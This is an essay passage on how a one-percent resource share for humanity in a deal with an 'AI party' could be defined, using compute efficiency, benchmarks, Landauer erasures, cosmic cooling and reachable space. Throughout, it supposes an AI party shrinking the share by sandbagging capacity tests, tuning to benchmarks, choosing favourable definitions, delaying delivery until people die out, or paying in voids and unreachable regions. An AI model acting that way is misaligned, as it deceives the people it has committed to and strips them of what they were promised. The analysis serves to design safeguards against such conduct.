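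For a civilization of digital minds, the cost of running a model matters more than the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to estimate how quickly technical progress reduces running costs. Competition should keep profit margins on these models low, so the price decline left after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware is mostly due to technical progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a figure from this line of work, a 3.2-fold improvement per year. Because that figure comes from a few models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates for training and arrives at 2.5-fold per year.

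The table shows what would happen if humanity kept one percent of the hardware but got none of the improvements for five years. It assumes that each yearly gain continues and applies to everything the AI party does.

| Yearly improvement | Humanity's part of useful output after five years |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli, combined) | 1 in 9,700 |
| 3.2-fold (Tadepalli, running models only) | 1 in 34,000 |
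| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1 in 770,000 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1 in 10 million |

Some evidence points against such steady gains. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found no detectable trend in energy used per benchmark point as newer open models came out. Scores rose, but in many cases so did energy use. The study compares whole models as released, including ones that use more energy to score higher, whereas the estimates in the table measure how little is needed to reach a fixed level of ability. The best energy figures were still 5 to 32 times better than those of the oldest models, depending on the hardware.

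The trend also can't continue forever, and a superintelligence might exhaust most of the possible improvements early. People would still be worse off if it kept those improvements secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A single lasting gap of that size would effectively reduce a one percent share to about one part in 2.2 million.

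These figures describe humanity's position relative to the AI party. People wouldn't lose any computing they already had, and those who only wanted to keep living as they were might not mind. But for anyone hoping to match the leading AIs, the figures may be too optimistic. Tadepalli argues that more copies of a weak researcher can't always replace a strong one, and that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If people's software can't do some tasks at all, extra hardware won't help with them.

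Publishing the algorithms might not be enough to close the gap. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress came from better training data, so people would also need the AI party's data and finished models. The models would be especially valuable because people could train smaller models on their output. DistilBERT, an early example of this method, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities using about 3 percent of the training compute.

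A promise of one percent of "effective compute", meaning operations multiplied by the efficiency of the software, would be hard to define. The efficiency multiplier depends on the size of the training run and on which older algorithm serves as the reference, so an AI party that could choose both could make a small delivery look large. In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they could explain depended on scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, beat an older design called the LSTM by a factor that grew as training runs got larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this dependence with an algorithm that doubles efficiency for a small training run but multiplies it by 1,000 for one ten billion times as large.

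### Could a benchmark be the unit?

The agreement could name a task instead of counting operations. Humanity might receive enough computing to perform that task one percent as often as the AI party could. Nobody seems to have proposed this, but it has the advantage that if the AI party withheld its algorithms, it would have to supply more hardware to make up for them.

The task would have to measure quantity, because one percent of a test score means very little. Ho and colleagues' scale has no natural zero, so they set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark. On that scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, scores 1.40. If the AI party scored 10, a model with one percent of that would score 0.1, far below Claude 2.0. Moving the zero would change what one percent amounts to. The choice of tests also matters, since splitting one benchmark into two similar ones doubles its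 weight.

Counting completed tasks avoids the problem of the zero, but the AI party could still deliver machines that were good at the named task and bad at everything else. Epoch AI notes that developers already tune models to do well on benchmarks. Abilities vary even without deliberate cheating. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. A share that equals one percent when measured by coding could be much more or less than that when measured by other work.

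People could guard against tuning by drawing tasks at random from a large secret set after the machines arrived. They would have to keep replacing the tasks, since most AI benchmarks stop distinguishing between good models within months or years. Over the lifetime of a star, whoever wrote the replacements would influence the size of the share more than the original agreement would.

The AI party could also do badly on purpose when people measured its capacity. If it completed only a thousandth as many tasks as it could, humanity's one percent would shrink to a thousandth of its proper size. Promising a fixed number of completed tasks would prevent this, but as the AI party's methods improved, that number would become a smaller fraction of what it could do.

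A benchmark seems more useful for checking a delivery than for setting its size. The agreement could guarantee specific hardware, enough power and cooling to run it, and access to the AI party's software. Surprise tests could then measure speed, memory and error rates.

### A few milligrams

One percent of the Sun's light could power 1.3 × 10^45 erasures per second at 300 K, so the promise of one percent is first written as that many operations per second. If the AI party supplied those operations with 130 tonnes of nearly error-free reversible computers, it might give up very little power. At one error in 10^20 operations, clearing the errors would take at least 38 kilowatts at 300 K, compared with the 3.8 × 10^24 watts in one percent of the Sun's light.

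People might benefit from that. Chips as efficient as those of 2026, using the whole one percent of sunlight, would perform 3.8 × 10^36 floating-point operations per second. Even if each of those counted as 10,000 elementary operations, the 130 tonnes of reversible computers would do about 35,000 times as much computation.

But if any interaction between particles counts as an operation, the AI party could hand over 2.5 milligrams of hydrogen and claim that the hydrogen already performs the promised number. Fusing it would release about 1.5 × 10^9 joules, or 430 kilowatt-hours. That is enough energy for 5.4 × 10^29 erasures at 300 K, which would last less than a trillionth of a second at the promised rate.

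## Waiting for a colder universe: how timing can empty a share

A joule can erase more bits in a colder universe, and the universe is cooling. An AI party that could wait long enough might get far more computation from a kilogram than people who used theirs soon. It could also delay giving people their share until doing so took almost none of its resources.

Sandberg and colleagues call this kind of waiting aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. They proposed it to explain why nobody has seen aliens. Old civilizations may have gathered their resources long ago and be storing them until the universe is colder. Bennett and colleagues replied in 2019 that the thermodynamics in this argument is wrong and that no civilization needs to wait yet. Both groups were writing about aliens, but the same physics applies to an AI party that delays using its resources or delivering what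 it owes.

### A trillion years of cooling

By Landauer's principle, halving the temperature doubles the number of bits a joule can erase. Even reversible computers have to erase some bits, so any civilization that computes for long enough will run out of energy. Refrigerating the computers doesn't help, because pumping their heat out to a warmer sky takes at least as much work as the cold saves. The best a civilization can do is use the coldest natural surroundings, which in the far future will be the background radiation.

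This radiation cools as space expands. Zibin, Moss and Scott (2007), in *The Evolution of the Cosmic Microwave Background*, calculate that its temperature is now falling by a millionth of a kelvin every 5,000 years. Once the expansion settles to its long-term rate, the temperature will halve about every 12 billion years. If dark energy stays constant, an observer in an otherwise empty universe sees a very faint thermal glow associated with the cosmic event horizon, at about 2.7 × 10^-30 K. This glow sets a floor on how cold the surroundings can get, and the background radiation disappears into it once it becomes colder than the glow.

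The temperature must halve about a hundred times to fall from 2.7 K to the floor. Sandberg and colleagues put the wait at 1.4 trillion years, although Zibin and colleagues, whom they cite, put it at about 1 trillion. Ćirković and Radujkov had earlier calculated 1.14 trillion.

At the temperature floor, erasing a bit takes 2.6 × 10^-53 joules instead of today's 2.6 × 10^-23, so the same energy allows 10^30 times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computation than that of the observable universe could today. On their figure of 6 × 10^52 kilograms for the observable universe, the Moon's mass-energy would be enough.

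The floor also gives a patient civilization a reason to stop waiting. If the sky cooled forever, waiting a little longer would always be better, and nobody would ever compute anything. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". With a floor, the total amount of computation is finite. Krauss and Starkman estimate in *Universal Limits on Computation* that a civilization could gather at most 3.5 × 10^67 joules in one place and process at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits if it uses all that energy at the floor temperature. At 2.7 K, the same energy would allow only about 1.4 × 10^90 erasures.

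Nearly all the benefit of waiting comes at the end, so a civilization would lose much of it by starting even slightly early. Energy used 12 billion years early powers half as many erasures, and energy used 120 billion years early powers a thousandth as many, even though a trillion years is a small part of the time the civilization has left.

### How cold a working computer can get

A civilization that uses energy also warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues model one as a black sphere of radius r that uses power P and radiates it into a sky at the floor temperature T_floor. Its own temperature is

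T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_floor^4]^(1/4),

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated power. With a radius of 50 megaparsecs (163 million light years), a power of just one watt would hold the sphere at 2.8 × 10^-11 K, ten billion billion times the temperature of the floor. Using energy more slowly keeps the sphere colder, but only weakly. Spreading the same store over 10,000 times as long yields ten times as many erasures.

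They calculate the results of three ways such a civilization could use up a supercluster's matter, which by their figures provides about 1.8 × 10^62 joules. The last column shows the gain over spending the same energy today.

| Working temperature | Power | Time to use the store | Erasures | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 10^33 years | 2.5 × 10^90 | 360,000 |
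| 10^-8 K | about 10^10 W | 5.7 × 10^44 years | 2 × 10^93 | 270 million |
| near 10^-30 K | about 10^-75 W | about 10^130 years | 10^115 | about 10^30 |

The warmest run is for a civilization that has to finish before protons decay, if they ever do. The paper gives 10^80 erasures for it, but the stated power, duration and temperature give about 10^90. The lower figure must be a slip, because it would mean that waiting yields fewer erasures than the 7 × 10^84 the same energy allows today.

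The full multiplier of 10^30 requires the coldest run, in which the computer would barely function. Radiation that cold carries entropy away so slowly that the computer would have to pause for about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider the run at 10^-8 K more realistic. Around that temperature, quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main source of memory errors, so further cooling no longer makes the memory more reliable. The sky will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. An AI party willing to wait that long might therefore hope for a multiplier of a few hundred million.

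It might have to wait longer than that. Ćirković and Radujkov warn that other sources of light will replace the background radiation as the main source of warmth in the sky, and could delay the floor by many orders of magnitude. In *Slysh haloes*, a paper about detecting cold alien computers, Garrett (2026) estimates that starlight already keeps a dark object in the Milky Way's disc at 3.5 to 4 K, however far it is from any one star.

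The physics of the floor is also unsettled. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) still treats it as an open question how to interpret Landauer's limit when the temperature comes from a horizon instead of from ordinary matter or radiation.

### Spending early and being paid late

Suppose the agreement gives humanity one percent of all mass, and each side may use its share whenever it likes. Humanity converts its mass into energy now, while the sky is at 2.7 K. The AI party waits until the universe has cooled to its lowest temperature. On Sandberg and colleagues' assumptions, the AI party then gets 10^30 times as many bit erasures from each kilogram, and it has 99 times as much mass. Humanity ends up with about 10^-32 of all the computation anyone ever does, even though it received every kilogram it was promised.

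More practical limits make the result less extreme but still very lopsided. If the AI party starts computing at 10^-8 K, humanity does one part in 27 billion of the total computation. If the AI party has to finish before protons decay, humanity does one part in 36 million.

People lose this much under the mass contract only if they convert all their matter into energy early. People who lived on fusion and kept the iron it produced could wait alongside the AI party until the sky was cold, then drop the iron into black holes. They would lose less than one percent of what their share could eventually do. People who only wanted food and warm houses would lose nothing by starting early, because a joule saved for a trillion years won't feed anyone for longer.

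Under a contract for a fixed number of erasures, the AI party can instead shrink the share by waiting. Suppose the parties work out how many erasures one percent of the observable universe could power today and write that number into the agreement. One percent is 6 × 10^50 kilograms, or 5.4 × 10^67 joules, which at 2.7 K is enough for 2 × 10^90 erasures. The agreement sets no date, so the AI party delivers once the sky has cooled to the floor temperature. Each erasure then takes 10^30 times less energy, and the AI party can meet its whole obligation with 6 × 10^20 kilograms of matter, which is less than the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres (9.4 × 10^20 kilograms).

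If the AI party instead delivered the share at 10^-8 K, it would need 2.2 × 10^42 kilograms, roughly the mass of the Milky Way including its dark matter. That is much more than the mass of Ceres but less than a hundred-millionth of the mass behind the original promise.

The late payment would also be very hard to use. By Sandberg and colleagues' formula, a radiator the size of a supercluster at the floor temperature needs about nine quadrillion years to shed the entropy of one erasure. Using the whole payment would take around 10^106 years. The agreement could prevent this by requiring a minimum rate of delivery, but the AI party would then have to supply warmer computers and much more energy.

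### One bit for one bit

Bennett and colleagues tried to turn the aestivation argument into an explicit model. Their model has a memory that fills up with random bits, a machine that erases them, a sky that cools on a fixed schedule, and a store of energy. They found that waiting helps only if the store is of an unusual kind that can supply a great deal of work but absorb almost no entropy. All the entropy from the memory then has to go into the sky, and the sky's temperature determines how much work that takes. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized the argument fairly, though the model was theirs.

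A few real systems might behave like that, but the universe today is full of matter that is out of equilibrium and can take in more entropy. A civilization can use that matter to erase one bit with one bit of negentropy today, just as it could in a trillion years.

It also gives up nothing by starting early. Suppose an owner uses the copper lumps at 400 K and 200 K to erase 1.2 × 10^22 bits in a sealed room. Both lumps end up at 300 K with all their heat still inside. When the sky cools to the floor, the owner can run an engine between the lumps and the sky and erase another 2.3 × 10^55 bits. An owner who left the lumps alone until then would get the same total, because the untouched pair would allow exactly 1.2 × 10^22 more erasures at that point, the number the first owner had already made.

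Releasing heat into the open sky while the sky is still warm wastes the energy's future value, because the owner can never use that energy against a colder background. Bennett and colleagues compare this to eating the seed corn. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared the negentropy people already hold to a bank account they can draw on early without penalty.

The reply also corrects the claim that cooling a computer always wastes resources. A charged battery can pump heat from one block of metal to another, leaving one cold and one hot. An ideal engine running between them could later recharge the battery, so cooling need not destroy the negentropy it uses. A civilization that wants cold memory because it makes fewer errors can therefore cool it now instead of waiting for the universe to get colder.

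### Greedy and patient owners

Waiting becomes worthwhile again after a civilization has used up the differences within its own stores. All its matter is then at one temperature, and the only difference left to exploit is the one between that matter and the sky. Dividing their formula for the work in a warm body by the cost of one erasure, Bennett and colleagues find the most bits that a store with heat capacity C at temperature T_R can erase under a colder sky at temperature T:

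N = C/(k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

They compare two ways of using such a store. A greedy owner exploits any temperature difference at once, running an engine until the store is as cold as today's sky, and again each time the sky cools a little more. A patient owner leaves the store insulated and uses it once, when the sky has reached its lowest temperature.

For one of the copper lumps at 300 K, the greedy owner gets 1.1 × 10^25 erasures in the first round and then practically nothing, because the lump cools along with the sky and stays close to its temperature. If the owner waits while the sky cools from 2.7 K to 1.35 K and then uses the temperature difference all at once, the lump yields 3.2 × 10^22 erasures. Using the difference in ten steps as the sky cools yields 2.6 × 10^21 in total, and using it in a hundred steps yields 2.5 × 10^20. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps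 cuts the yield by a factor of about ten, and an owner that never pauses gets nothing after the first round.

The owner who waits gets 1.2 × 10^55 erasures from the same lump. When the sky is much colder than the store, the formula is close to C × T_R/(kT ln 2), so halving the sky's temperature doubles the yield. Bennett and colleagues agree with the original argument on this point.

They set two conditions for this incentive to apply. The civilization must control all the matter it can reach well enough to stop any of it from wasting negentropy. It must also have used that matter until everything is at the same temperature, so that only gravity could still produce more entropy. Until then, it can keep erasing bits by finding more matter or by trapping background radiation in an insulated box.

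People with a fixed share would reach this point long before the AI party did. If the agreement limits them to one percent of the matter, they can't postpone the choice by taking more. They would have to either wait for a colder sky or vent heat into the present one, while the AI party was still working through the other 99 percent.

### The two contracts again

If the rebuttal holds, humanity would keep its full one percent under the mass contract. Each kilogram holds the same negentropy whichever side owns it, and it doesn't matter that people use theirs first. If people put their waste entropy into stores they control and keep those stores insulated, they can do one percent of all the erasures ever done.

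That would be difficult for a society that uses a lot of power. Garrett notes that no civilization can store a star's output indefinitely, because chemical stores can hold only about one electronvolt per atom, the typical energy of a chemical bond. At that limit, a store with the mass of the Moon would fill in about a day if it took in one percent of the Sun's light. People would have to radiate most of the energy they used and would lose its future value, as Sandberg and colleagues' argument predicts. The loss would be proportional to the energy radiated, so people who used a thousandth of their mass-energy this way could still do 99.9 percent of what they could have done later.

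Under the contract for 2 × 10^90 erasures, the rebuttal removes the AI party's reason to delay. Providing the erasures uses 2 × 10^90 bits of negentropy whether the AI party does it now or in a trillion years, as long as it draws on stores that can absorb the entropy. An AI party with most of the universe would have such stores, so it couldn't honestly say that providing the erasures now would be wasteful.

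Prompt delivery wouldn't make the share any larger, however. If the AI party can eventually use all its mass-energy under the coldest sky, it could erase about 2 × 10^122 bits. The debt is only 10^-32 of that, because the parties calculated it from the energy needed to dump entropy into today's sky. To get a real one percent, people would need a claim on the negentropy itself, including what a colder sky will add to it.

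### Matter that is worthless today

A store's future value depends mostly on how much heat it holds, and very little on whether that heat is useful now. Once the universe has cooled to the floor temperature, two copper lumps both at 300 K, which have no negentropy of their own today, are worth the same as the unequal pair to within one part in 10^33.

This gives the AI party a way to shrink a share of negentropy. Suppose there are 100 pairs of lumps with one hot and one cold, and 9,900 pairs with both lukewarm. The agreement gives humanity one percent of the negentropy available today, so humanity receives one of the hot-and-cold pairs and the AI party keeps the other 99. Nobody divides the lukewarm pairs, which are useless today, and the AI party takes them too. Once the sky is cold enough, all 10,000 pairs are worth practically the same, and humanity's one pair is only about 0.01 percent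 of the total.

Even matter as cold as today's sky gains value in this way. The formula gives zero for a lump at 2.7 K under a 2.7 K sky, but about 10^53 erasures for the same lump at the floor, if it stays insulated. (Real copper holds much less heat at such temperatures, which would reduce the figure but not to zero.)

Inert matter can also be used to build boxes that trap background radiation. An empty box with the volume of the Earth would hold about 45 million joules of it, roughly the energy in a litre and a half of petrol. If the walls kept that radiation in until the sky cooled to its minimum temperature, it would be enough to erase nearly 2 × 10^60 bits. An owner with spare matter who was willing to wait could therefore collect a resource missing from any present-day inventory of fuel.

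A share of all mass has problems with iron and thin gas, but it does include the matter that looks worthless now. An agreement measured in negentropy could also include this matter by dividing matter in equilibrium separately, with one percent going to humanity and 99 percent to the AI party.

Bennett and colleagues also suggest, half in jest, that a powerful civilization might store ordinary matter by turning it into dark matter, which interacts so little that it would hardly gain entropy. If humanity were entitled to one percent of whatever ordinary matter existed on the day its share was handed over, an AI party that could do this would shrink that share by storing its own matter beforehand.

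### What neither side has settled

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their model, which treats the sky as an unlimited heat sink whose only important property is its temperature. The real background radiation also thins out as space expands, and a civilization in a limited region may be able to reach only a finite number of its photons. If so, they write, their rebuttal could fail along with the argument it answers. They also mention the limits of insulation, the size of atoms, and the slowing exchange of heat with a thinning sky. They leave open whether waiting would help at all in a more realistic model, even for a civilization that had used up everything else.

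The photon's mass may be another obstacle. Physicists usually take it to be zero, but experiments show only that it is below 10^-18 electronvolts. At the temperatures needed for the full gain, a mass as small as about 10^-35 electronvolts would matter, and no experiment comes close to ruling that out.

Garrett, writing in August 2026, calls the benefit of aestivation disputed and repeats the rebuttal's main point, that waste entropy can go into matter far from equilibrium now. He is more interested in civilizations that move somewhere cold instead of waiting. An object 550 times as far from the Sun as Earth would settle at about 12 K, where a joule can erase 25 times as many bits as at 300 K. But each watt would require about 425 square metres of radiator, compared with a thousandth of a square metre at 300 K. By these figures, powering computers at 12 K with one percent of the Sun's light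 would require radiators covering about 2 percent of a sphere at that distance.

Garrett also discusses a 2023 analysis by Wright that makes a case for hotter computers. For a complete shell around a star, doubling the rate of computation by moving the shell outwards takes sixteen times as much mass, so a civilization that is short of material should build small and hot. Garrett thinks comets and other debris could supply enough material, but says nobody can know in advance whether energy or mass would be the tighter limit. For people with a guaranteed share, the terms of the agreement could determine which limit is tighter. If it gave them plenty of energy and little matter, they would have to run hot computers and would get fewer erasures from each joule.

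Moving outwards gains at most a factor of about a hundred over room temperature, since nowhere in the sky is much colder than 2.7 K except the horizons of large black holes. That is small compared with what waiting might offer, but people could have it within their lifetimes.

### Who can afford to wait

How much a civilization should care about a gain in a trillion years depends on how heavily it discounts the future. Sandberg and colleagues argue that advanced civilizations would discount it very little. People discount partly because they might not survive to enjoy a reward, and a mature civilization would have removed most threats to its existence. A civilization of digital minds could also pause itself, so that the wait felt like an instant. And although it makes sense to discount the price of goods, it may make no sense to discount happiness or knowledge just because they come later.

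Waiting would be worthwhile only at an extraordinarily low discount rate. A joule's purchasing power doubles about every 12 billion years, a return of about 6 × 10^-11 a year. If the owner's chance of losing its store were more than about one in 17 billion a year, waiting would bring no expected gain. Someone who discounted the future at one percent a year wouldn't wait more than about 6,900 years, even for a multiplier of 10^30.

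Overcoming Bias adds that a sleeping civilization would need to stay active enough to notice and respond to an attack. Krauss and Starkman calculate that if dark energy grows stronger with time, the temperature associated with the horizon will rise, and a civilization will get more done by computing earlier than by waiting.

An AI might meet these conditions better than humanity could. It might not age, could pause, and might be able to bind its future self to a plan. Humanity is billions of people who can't sleep for a trillion years and who differ in how long they are willing to wait. Sandberg and colleagues say their scenario needs enough coordination to overcome such differences. Without it, people would use up some of their share early even if everyone agreed that waiting was best for humanity as a whole.

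Differences in patience also create an opportunity to trade. People could run the world at its present energy use for a million years on the mass-energy of seven million tonnes of matter. An AI party that expected to multiply the value of each kilogram could offer them thousands of times that amount immediately in return for the rest of their share. Both sides might be pleased, but later generations would have no say in the sale and nothing left to live on when the payment ran out. Keeping most of the share in trust, as Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed for Inheritance Day, would prevent one generation from selling all of it.

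Conversely, an offer could ask people to give up resources now for a reward later. In an online discussion of Sandberg and colleagues' paper, one commenter imagined an old civilization asking younger ones to upload their minds and clear their part of space. In return, they would get more computation in the far future than they could get any other way. The younger civilizations might do very well if the old one kept its word. But a trillion years before the reward was due, they would have given up everything they could use to enforce the deal.

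The same discussion raised a problem for any AI party made up of several AIs. Waiting works only if all of them wait, because an AI that quickly used resources to copy itself could soon outgrow those saving theirs. A share that people had agreed to take later would be an easy target, because it would be unused and no owner would be awake to defend it.

A patient AI party might not let people choose when to use their share. Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping civilization to leave automatic guards behind to stop anyone from wasting resources in its territory, for instance by banning self-copying probes. These guards could treat a human city that radiated its heat into a 2.7 K sky as waste. The AI party might offer to hold humanity's share until the universe was colder, arguing that people would then get 10^30 times as much from it. It would have little reason to hand the share over quickly,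 and if people died out in the meantime, it would no longer owe the share to anyone.

The agreement should therefore let people take their share when they choose and use it as they like, including in ways that the AI party considers wasteful. It should also charge the AI party interest on anything delivered late. A rate of six billionths of one percent a year would cancel the savings from waiting for the universe to cool, but it would do nothing for people who needed the resources within their lifetimes. One percent a year would protect them much better. At that rate, if the AI party delayed the whole share, its debt would grow from one percent of all resources to all of them in about 460 years.

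## A share of reachable space

If the share were measured by territory, the parties wouldn't need to know in advance what will be valuable. If humanity owned one percent of the space that anyone from Earth can reach, it would own the stars, gas and black holes there, the lukewarm matter that looks worthless today, and the cold sky into which its machines could dump heat. It would also own anything there that later proved useful. One candidate is dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion of space speed up. Each cubic light year contains the equivalent of about a twelfth of the Moon's mass in dark energy, and expansion keeps adding more. Nobody knows how to extract it, but the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* that if people could, it would dwarf every other energy source.

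Borders are also easy to check, since a telescope can show which side of a line a galaxy is on. But measuring shares in cubic light years gives the centre of a galaxy the same value as an equal volume of near-vacuum, and a nearby region the same value as one that nobody could reach for 100 billion years.

### How far anyone can go

Space is expanding, so a distant galaxy gets farther away while a ship is travelling towards it. Astronomers often use comoving distance, which factors out the expansion. A galaxy now 10 billion light years away stays at a comoving distance of about 10 billion light years, which changes only slightly because of the galaxy's own motion. A border defined by comoving distance therefore keeps nearly the same galaxies inside it.

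Light leaving Earth today covers one comoving light year in its first year and less in each later year, because the space it crosses has stretched. Since the expansion is speeding up, these yearly distances shrink fast enough that their total is finite. Ord calculates the total as 16.5 billion light years, assuming the density of dark energy never changes. This is the present distance of the cosmic event horizon, and nothing leaving Earth now can ever reach a place beyond it.

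The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are beyond the event horizon, so people can see them as they were long ago but can never visit them. Fewer than 5 percent of observable galaxies are still within reach. If the agreement promised one percent of the observable universe, the AI party could therefore meet that promise entirely with places no one can ever reach.

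Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside the horizon. About three of them become unreachable every year, as the radius of the reachable sphere shrinks by one light year. Waiting a million years before setting out would put about 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years would put about 20 percent out of reach.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gave a figure of about 4 billion galaxies, which matches the 4.13 billion that Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours*. Ord's figure is higher mainly for two reasons. His sphere has 1.9 times the volume, mainly because he counts everything that light could reach, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg count only what a probe launched at 99 percent of light speed could reach. He also assumes about 2.2 times as many galaxies in the same volume. Armstrong and Sandberg start from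 170 billion galaxies in the observable universe, a figure that *A Map of the Universe* gives for bright galaxies alone, while Ord uses a later estimate that implies 400 billion. Ord also rounds his result up from 17.5 billion.

Even the higher figure may leave out many small, faint galaxies. An agreement that counted galaxies would let the AI party hand over the faintest ones. Volume therefore has an advantage as a unit, though that advantage may not hold once the parties have to specify how much volume is reachable.

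### Whose top speed?

Armstrong and Sandberg studied how easily a civilization could spread between galaxies. They designed small self-copying probes that a launcher near the Sun would fire straight at other galaxies. Each probe would use a rocket only to slow down on arrival. The type of rocket limits the launch speed, because a faster probe needs more fuel to brake. They paired fission rockets with a launch speed of 50 percent of light speed, fusion with 80 percent, and antimatter with 99 percent. In every case, six hours or less of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes to all the galaxies in range.

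The last column of the table shows what one percent of each region would be worth to an AI party with the fastest probes.

| Launch speed | Farthest distance (parsecs) | Bright galaxies in range | One percent of this region, as a fraction of the fastest probe's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.24 × 10^9 | 116 million | 0.028% |
| 80% | 2.33 × 10^9 | 762 million | 0.18% |
| 99% | 4.09 × 10^9 | 4.13 billion | 1% |

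The AI party could propose calculating the total reachable space on the assumption that ships use fission rockets, on the reasonable-sounding grounds that engineers already understand fission. Once people had signed, it could launch antimatter probes, which would reach farther. Because volume grows as the cube of distance, humanity's one percent would amount to less than 0.03 percent of what the AI party could take.

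Refuelling would widen the gap. The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. A ship that stops along the way and gets back up to speed each time can keep its average speed nearly constant. Ord shows that its range, as a fraction of light's range, then equals its average speed as a fraction of light speed. At half the speed of light it could travel 8.25 billion light years, about twice as far as Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probe. If the AI party refuelled and averaged 99 percent of light speed, one percent of the region the coasting fission probe could reach would be only 0.015 percent of the region the AI party could reach.

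It could even argue that travel between galaxies is impossible. *If the stars were given out today* takes the Milky Way's 100 billion stars as a sensible lower bound on what Earth's descendants will settle, and the 2 × 10^21 stars inside the horizon as an upper bound. With eight billion people, a one percent share comes to 2.5 billion stars per person at the upper bound and one star for every eight people at the lower bound.

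Until the AI party's probes left, people would find it hard to disprove a low estimate of their top speed. Defining the total by the event horizon is safer, because light's range doesn't depend on anyone's technology.

### The outermost one percent

If the share is a fraction of the volume inside the horizon, the AI party can't understate the total, but it can give humanity the outermost part. The outermost one percent of the sphere's volume is a shell about 55 million light years thick. To reach even the shell's inner surface, a ship would have to leave today and average more than 99.67 percent of light speed, so none of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would get there. After about 55 million years, even light could no longer reach any of the shell. A share spread evenly through the sphere would lose only about one percent of its volume in that time.

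An agreement could require that people can reach their share, but they might still wait a long time to get there. Ord calculates that a civilization travelling at light speed would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90 percent within 60 billion, and 99 percent within 100 billion. Many of today's stars would have burned out before people reached the farthest galaxies. An AI party that arrived earlier could also have used up the fuel.

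The date for measuring the total matters too. Suppose people are entitled to one percent of whatever is reachable from Earth on the day they claim it. If they wait 10 billion years, about 80 percent of the galaxies will be out of reach. If they wait 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the Milky Way's neighbourhood, will remain. One percent of those is about half a galaxy, while an AI party that had sent out probes on the first day could by then hold billions of galaxies.

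### Paying in voids

Matter in the universe forms a web. Galaxy clusters lie at its nodes, filaments connect them, thin walls stretch between the filaments, and large voids fill the rest. *Caught in the Cosmic Web* (Hellwing, Cautun and colleagues, 2020) analyses a computer simulation in which voids took up 78.8 percent of the volume but held 13.7 percent of the mass. Nodes held 13.4 percent of the mass in 0.045 percent of the volume.

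A void therefore has about 17 percent of the universe's average density, and a node has about 300 times that average. If the AI party provided humanity's one percent of space entirely in voids, people would get 0.17 percent of the matter. It could probably provide even less matter, since it would need only a small part of the voids and could choose the emptiest.

These fractions are fairly consistent across simulations. The same method gave voids about 15 percent of the mass in *Evolution of the cosmic web* (2014), and *Voids and the Cosmic Web* (2016) puts their volume at about 77 percent. The fractions vary more with the method used to draw the boundaries. *Tracing the cosmic web* (2017) compared methods and found that voids took up about 40, 70 or 90 percent of space, depending on the definition. A clause that banned using voids to meet humanity's share would therefore need to specify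 the definition, and the AI party would want the one that labelled the least space as void.

The little matter in voids is also hard to use. Most galaxies as massive as the Milky Way are in filaments and nodes. If ordinary matter is spread in the same way as total mass, a void has about one hydrogen atom per 25 cubic metres, making it even thinner than the intergalactic gas that the AI party might hand over if the share were set in kilograms.

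Voids also keep losing matter, because gravity pulls it towards the denser walls and filaments around them. *Baryons in the Cosmic Web of IllustrisTNG* (2018), which uses another set of simulations, found that voids' share of the universe's mass has fallen steadily. If humanity owned the voids and the AI party owned everything around them, some of humanity's matter would drift across the border without anybody taking it.

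A void contains as much dark energy as any other region of the same size, so people who expected to learn how to use dark energy might accept voids willingly. Everyone else would be giving up most of their matter for a resource they could probably never use.

### When clusters lose touch

Gravity holds galaxy groups and clusters together while the space between them grows. Eventually the gaps will grow so quickly that not even light can cross them. Ord expects this to happen in about 150 billion years, and he cites earlier estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion. After that, people in one group or cluster won't be able to visit, trade with or message people in any other.

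Trade between two clusters has to stop before contact does, because it requires a reply. In the long run, the comoving distance that light can still cross halves about every 12 billion years, so the last exchange must begin roughly 12 billion years before the clusters lose contact altogether. A traveller leaving Earth today can go no farther than 8.2 billion light years and still return. That range covers an eighth of the reachable volume and contains about 2 billion galaxies. If humanity's territory were scattered evenly, people who set out from Earth could never bring anything back from seven eighths of it.

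Krauss and Starkman derived their limit on computation, 1.35 × 10^120 bits, from this geometry. They imagine a shell of self-copying machines spreading from home at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it back. Radiation sent from beyond the halfway distance never arrives, and expansion weakens the radiation that does. In their simplest model, a civilization can gather 1/64 of the energy of the matter inside the horizon.

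Their fraction looks too low. The formula accounts for the matter in each layer of space thinning out as the universe expands, but not for the growth of the layer itself. If the amount of matter in each layer stays constant, the same model gives about 1/22, which would roughly triple the limit. That makes little difference to a number with 120 zeros, and the total is still finite.

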